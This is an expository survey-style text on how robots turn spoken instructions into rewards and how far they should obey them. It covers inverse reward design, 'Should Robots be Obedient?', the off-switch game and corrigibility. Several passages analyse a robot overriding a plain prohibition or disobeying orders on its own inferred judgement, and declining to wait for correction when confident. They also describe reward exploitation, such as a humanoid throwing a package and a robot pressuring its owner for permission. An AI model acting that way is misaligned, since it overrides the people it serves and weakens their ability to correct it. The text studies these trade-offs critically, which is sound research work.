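A temperature above 1 makes the system less confident. For example, if it gives two objects probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

The words used to fit T made a large difference. Khan first fitted T on words from the system's training data and got 0.61, which made the system more confident. On a test with new synonyms, fillers and speech-recognition errors, the system then committed to the wrong object in 15.2% of instructions. Fitting T on a separate set of words gave 5.29 and reduced wrong commitments to 5.0%, but it also reduced correct ones from 65.0% to 59.0%. The test used generated sentences and no physical robot, so error rates with real speakers may differ.

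Raising the threshold τ from 0.85 to 0.95 did not remove the remaining errors. It changed none of the system's decisions, because the first probability to pass 0.85 was always above 0.95 as well. When the system misinterpreted a word with high confidence, it did not ask a question.

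## Instructions treated as specifications, as commands and as evidence

A robot whose owner tells it to "avoid the rug" may know which trajectories fit that instruction, but it can use the instruction in three ways. It can treat it as a *specification*, translate it into a reward function and maximise that function. It can treat it as a *command* and carry out a trajectory that fits it, whatever the robot believes about the owner. Or it can treat it as *evidence*, update its belief about the owner's reward and act on that belief.

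If the sentence is complete and correct, all three treatments normally keep the robot off the rug. But suppose the owner has forgotten about a tray of wet paint on the route around it. A translated reward that adds 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 2 for crossing the rug gives the robot no reason to avoid the paint, and neither does the command. A robot that treats the sentence as evidence keeps its earlier belief about paint, because the sentence doesn't mention it. Hopefully, that belief is that people don't want paint on their floors.

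Suppose the owner misspoke and meant the tiles, which are wet. A robot that treats the instruction as a specification or a command will still go over them. A robot that treats it as evidence might notice the mop in the owner's hand and discount the words. But it might also discount an instruction that the owner meant exactly as stated, because it can't see the owner's reason for giving it.

### Learning rewards from words

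Early systems learned from demonstrations how to translate commands into reward functions. In 2015, James MacGlashan and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to do this for English commands, but they had to design the range of possible rewards by hand. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues replaced the hand-designed rewards with a neural network that takes a command and the robot's view of a room and outputs a reward. They argued that rewards should carry over to new places better than policies do, because a reward function for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to recognise a fruit bowl and doesn't have to produce a different route in every house, as a policy does.

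Fu and colleagues' training method computes the best behaviour under the current reward and compares it with ten demonstrations of the task. It then raises the reward for whatever appears more often in the demonstrations than in the computed behaviour, and lowers the reward for whatever appears less often. They used 1,413 simulated household tasks across 76 house layouts. The learned rewards carried over to new houses, while networks that turned commands directly into actions did poorly. The language was simple, since every command had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". A robot with a new reward has to practise before it can act well, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow or too dangerous in a new house.

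*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) trains one network to recognise the end states that satisfy an instruction, and a policy that learns by trial and error how to reach them. The recogniser can also serve as the reward for training other policies. Fu and colleagues object that a robot maximising such a recogniser in a new environment is not guaranteed to behave like an expert. The recogniser also suits "go to the sofa" better than "avoid the rug", which has no end state to recognise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) learned a policy and a reward together for vision-based indoor navigation, and generated extra goals to describe the trajectories they already had.

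### Language models as translators

In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes several candidate reward programs. A simulated robot trains on each, and the model revises the best program using statistics about the rewards it produced. Those statistics don't show how the robot behaved. When the task was to walk up to a package and push it to a target, Eureka's reward led a simulated humanoid to throw the package.

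In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, uses videos of the trained robot to score each one, describes what went wrong and rewrites the reward code. The process runs for five rounds. In the package task, an early version of the humanoid leaned its chest against the box. GPT-5 detected this and changed the code so that pushing earned no reward unless both hands touched the box.

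On four humanoid tasks, the resulting behaviour scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. It completed the tasks slightly less often than Eureka's did. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the scores were closer, at 0.95, 0.87 and 0.68 in the same order. GPT-4.1 gave these scores by watching videos, and GPT-5 had revised the rewards the same way, so some of the improvement may be behaviour that looks right to this kind of model.

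Translation can also lose the order in which someone wants things done. An ordinary reward program uses only the current state and action, so its reward can't depend on whether the robot carried an apple or an egg on its last trip. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have the language model write two programs. One rewards the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other rewards how the robot carries out the current subtask. They tested this in three simulations. In a rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next and keep out of danger zones while carrying them. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In a cooking task, it had to chop vegetables in a given order.

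The table shows how often the trained agent followed the whole specification as well as possible. For the two kinds of written reward, it includes only the rewards that let the agent finish the task.

| Simulation | Task reward only | One reward program | Two reward programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Cooking | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people who watched videos from the rescue and cooking tasks also rated the agents with two programs as more faithful. For the chopping order, those agents averaged 4.47 out of 5, while agents with a single program averaged 1.70. A single program could have expressed the chopping order, but the language model had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and it nearly always failed. In the household task, the single programs penalised being near the stool only at the moment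 of picking up or putting down, so the agents followed the stool rule less well than agents with no such penalty. The comparison somewhat favours the two programs, because the researchers had already divided the specification into a part about order and a part about manner.

Numerical trade-offs are even harder to infer from an instruction. "Keep the patient's blood sugar safe without spending too much" doesn't determine how much to spend to reduce a given risk. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) found that asking a language model to write the whole reward often worked badly, even with a very detailed description of the true reward. On an insulin task in which health came first, the written reward's ranking of trajectories scored 0.16 with no description of the objective and 0.21 with the detailed one, on a scale from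 −1 to 1.

Their own method, EARS, asks the language model for comparisons instead. Two language models first agree on a short list of features, such as time spent at a dangerous blood sugar level. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes by picking totals for those features, and a language model given the description chooses the better outcome in each pair. EARS then looks for weights that fit these choices. With a description of the kind a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 on the insulin task, compared with 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same description. It also did better in most other cases, but worse on one of the two traffic objectives. Another language model had written the descriptions from the true rewards, so nothing important was missing from them, whereas real descriptions will have gaps.

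### A translated reward as evidence

Translating an instruction into a reward more accurately can't recover what the speaker never thought to mention. Inverse reward design was made for this problem. It has a robot treat a written reward as an observation about what its author wants. The method also applies to a translated reward, with one change.

Let r̃_λ be the reward that a language model writes for the instruction λ, and M the room the speaker had in mind. Suppose the speaker can foresee roughly how a robot with that reward would behave in that room. The translation then supplies a grounding function,

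$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) = \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r_\lambda, M)$$

where π is the behaviour that results from planning with r̃_λ in M. The probability of the instruction then follows from the Boltzmann formula as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same formula with the written reward in place of λ. Their engineer chose the numbers in the reward, whereas the owner chose only words. If the language model wrote −2 for crossing the rug, the size of that penalty is the model's estimate. A robot that treated it as the owner's choice would be learning about the language model. The choice set should therefore contain sentences, and the translated reward should matter only through the behaviour it leads to.

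Suppose an owner says "avoid the rug" while picturing a room without paint, but the real room contains a paint tray. An owner who hates paint on the floor and one who doesn't care are equally likely to give this instruction, so a robot that treats it as evidence doesn't change its belief about paint. If the robot already thought there was an even chance that driving through paint would reduce the reward by 4, it still expects a loss of 2 and will go well out of its way to avoid the tray. A robot that maximised a reward translated from the instruction would expect no loss and drive through the paint.

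However, the robot's belief that owners dislike paint on the floor has to come from its prior. A robot that thought owners were as likely to enjoy the paint as to mind it would expect a loss of zero on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case instead of the average.

"Inverse Reward Design" used simulated maps to test the idea of treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote a reward for terrain that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faced maps with 5% lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence drove into lava less often than robots that took it literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings on every terrain the designer had seen, but one of them registered lava as the target. The designer could have meant either sensor, so the robot headed for a target on which both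 agreed.

The method did worse when the reward relied on the output of a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. Code for "avoid the rug" will probably rely on a rug detector in the same way. If the detector labels a sheepskin as bare floor, both the translated reward and the inference based on it will miss the sheepskin.

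A related danger is that a robot learns a rule at the wrong level of generality. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person wants liquids kept away from electronics. This mistake would not show until the robot had to carry a dry sandwich past the laptop, or a glass of water past a radio. The GIFT system uses a language model to put the person's intent into words, then matches new objects to familiar ones that play the same role. Under "pack art supplies", for instance, modelling clay can stand in for a paintbrush.

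### What a robot can gain by disobeying

Treating an instruction as a command makes these mistakes less likely, but it also makes the robot repeat the owner's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the resulting loss. In each round of its model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or takes the action it infers is best from all the orders so far. The person knows the reward weights θ and chooses orders by the Boltzmann formula.

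"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its average estimate of the person's reward parameters θ, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns θ, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

The owner from the first rug example valued the path across the rug at −9 and the path around it at −8. With β = 1, this owner orders the worse path 27% of the time. A robot that knows the weights and always goes around therefore gains 0.27 units of reward per trip on average. This equals the owner's average shortfall ε, the most that any robot can gain by disobeying. The possible gain is larger with less reliable people, but their orders are also noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn enough to achieve it.

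These results assume that the robot knows every feature the person cares about. Suppose a baby is asleep beside the detour, which makes that path 5 units worse, but the robot has features only for rug squares and steps. The owner says "go across the rug". The robot has learned that this owner minds it crossing the rug, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the detour. That loses 4 units, as much as the robot gains by disobeying on about 15 ordinary trips.

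In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could perform worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still performed better than blindly obedient ones. So it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

A robot that estimates the weights θ by maximum likelihood, and so ignores its prior, obeys the first order whenever some weights would make that order best. Its actions also don't depend on the β it assumes, because a wrong β rescales all the weights but doesn't change how they rank actions. A robot that uses the posterior average has neither property, although it does best when its model is right.

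Milli and colleagues turn the first property into a test for missing features. If speed is the robot's only feature, a linear reward always favours either the fastest or the slowest option, so no weight makes "drive at medium speed" the best order. A robot that often receives orders it can't explain probably lacks a feature. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds, then calculates the share of those orders it would have obeyed if each had been its first. If the share is clearly below one, it keeps obeying. This protected the robots with missing features and did not reduce the performance of the others after the first ten rounds. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should lean toward obedience.

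### When inference overrides a prohibition

Orders in that model are single actions. When orders are sentences, the worry is that a robot will hear a plain prohibition, reason about what its owner really wants, and do what it was told not to do.

This can happen even when the robot's arithmetic is correct. Suppose the owner can give the same three instructions as in the rug example, with β = 2, and the detour reduces the reward by 0.5. The robot knows that its owner wants it at the goal (b = 1) but thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner minds wheels on the rug (a = 2 instead of a = 0). The owner says "avoid the rug". An owner who minds says this 51% of the time and one who doesn't says it 23% of the time, so the robot raises its estimate of that chance to 20%. It now expects a reward of 0.61 for crossing the rug and 0.5 for going round, so it drives over the rug.

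If the owner repeats the instruction and the robot counts it as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 35% and the robot obeys. But a robot that ignores repetitions, to avoid counting the same evidence twice, would drive over the rug however often the owner objected. It would need to take into account that people who don't mind it driving over the rug rarely repeat the instruction.

The assumed β matters here too. With β = 10, one "avoid the rug" would make the robot 94% sure that the owner minds. Erring toward a low β, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, protects the robot from learning too much from a slip, but it also makes the robot more likely to dismiss a sincere instruction as a slip.

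Defenders of the evidence view reply that an uncertain robot has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let u be how much the owner gains if the robot crosses instead of going round. A robot that acts on its own judgement gets the better of E[u] and 0. A robot that waits at the edge of the rug, and crosses only if a perfectly rational owner lets it, gets

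$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0)$$

In the example, u is 0.5 if the owner doesn't mind and −1.5 if they do. Crossing without waiting has an expected gain of 0.11. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.40 if the owner is perfectly rational and 0.28 if they decide with β = 2, so the robot should wait in both cases.

The reply depends on the robot still being uncertain. Milli and colleagues describe obedience in this game as the result of a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. With β = 2, a robot that puts the probability that the owner minds below about 9% expects to do better by crossing without waiting, because it expects the owner to stop it by mistake too often. If it started below about 4%, it would still be under that threshold after hearing "avoid the rug". A robot that is confident because its reward model lacks a feature has the least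 reason to defer when the owner most needs it to.

The argument also depends on the owner being there to object. The robot has already used the information in the instruction it heard, so waiting is valuable only for the owner's future answer. If the owner has left for work, the robot gains nothing by waiting at the edge of the rug.

A person may have no way to correct a robot's mistaken belief about what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who each have one block left to place in a shape. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot thinks this is only 20% likely. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building that shape would always do this, and someone building the other would do it half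 the time, so the probability rises only to one third. The robot then puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have become certain of the wrong shape. Whenever the initial probability is below one third, no move by the person works, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

Their remedy is pragmatic interpretation, in which the robot assumes that the person chooses each move with its reaction in mind. A block at the side then signals the shape with both blocks at the side, and a block on top signals the other shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot follows the signal regardless of its prior beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is the best possible way to cooperate when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. However, the preference behind the signal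 can be very slight, so the person may have to be extremely rational for the robot to detect it. Someone who wants the other shape but happens to place the side block first will also get the wrong result, a known risk of assuming that people are trying to teach. Still, a person who knows the convention can get either shape, which was not possible with the literal robot.

A prohibition is already a convention of this kind, since few people who don't mind about the rug will say "avoid the rug". A designer can use that fact directly, by keeping the instruction as a command and using the belief only to choose among the trajectories that comply:

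$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi \in G(\lambda^*)} \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid \lambda^*, \Lambda]$$

In the example, this robot goes round the rug even though it is 80% sure that the owner wouldn't mind it crossing. If a tray of wet paint blocks the detour, the command keeps the robot off the rug and its belief about paint keeps it out of the tray, so it stops and can ask. The robot gives up the gain that Milli and colleagues calculated, because it now follows the owner's mistaken orders too. It also relies on a correct consistent set, and if it grounds "avoid the rug" as a route across the rug, it will follow that misreading. If someone has fallen on the far side of the rug, the robot should cross it. Most designers would want some exception for emergencies, so they would have to decide how serious a situation must be before the robot may break the rule.

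### Rules, rights and duties

All of this assumes that an instruction reflects some reward. For some instructions, that is doubtful.

The instruction "use the lift on exactly one of your two trips" can't be captured by giving the robot a separate reward for each trip and adding them up. The two acceptable combinations (lift then stairs, stairs then lift) would have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones (lift twice, stairs twice), so they couldn't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure to prove that some tasks have no step-by-step reward. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction", when any direction will do.

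The earlier example, "take the lift at most once", is a borderline case, because step-by-step rewards cannot express it only if all three acceptable combinations must be equally good. If the owner doesn't mind the robot preferring some of them to others, a reward of 1 for each use of the stairs is enough, since taking the lift twice then earns the least reward.

These limits don't apply to rewards for whole trajectories. A function r(ξ) that gives 1 if the trajectory contains exactly one lift ride and 0 otherwise expresses the instruction perfectly. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that such rewards are difficult to learn. A robot can therefore hold a belief about r(ξ) that it can't pass on to an ordinary learning program without giving that program a memory, such as a note that it has already taken the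 lift. In Qian and colleagues' system, the program that rewards the choice of the next subtask has a small memory of this kind, because its reward depends partly on the previous subtask. Even when a task doesn't depend on history, a reward that suits one room may not suit the next. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable step-by-step reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

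Rules that someone refuses to trade against anything else are harder to express, even with whole trajectories. If reading the owner's letters reduces the reward by 1,000, the robot will read them for anything worth 1,001. An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because every plan carries some tiny chance that the robot will see a letter. Every plan then becomes infinitely bad, and the robot can't choose between them. A designer can instead limit the probability of reading a letter to one in a million and maximise the reward within that limit. In any one situation, some penalty would usually have the same effect, but its size varies between situations, so no fixed weight in θ can represent the rule.

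Rights are more complicated because their holders can waive them. A trajectory reward can express "Don't read my letters unless I say so" if the trajectory includes what people say and the reward penalises reading a letter without permission. But under that reward, permission the robot gets by nagging the owner for an hour counts the same as permission the owner gives freely. The designer then has to penalise nagging too, and then any other form of pressure the robot finds.

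People also pass on rules that aren't their own. A tenant who says "don't use the lift after ten" may be repeating the building manager's rule. A robot that compares this with the other instructions the tenant could have given will conclude that the tenant dislikes the lift at night. Its candidate rewards should include one in which the tenant wants to avoid trouble with the manager. That reward explains the instruction equally well, and it predicts that the tenant will send the robot down by lift at midnight in a building without the rule.
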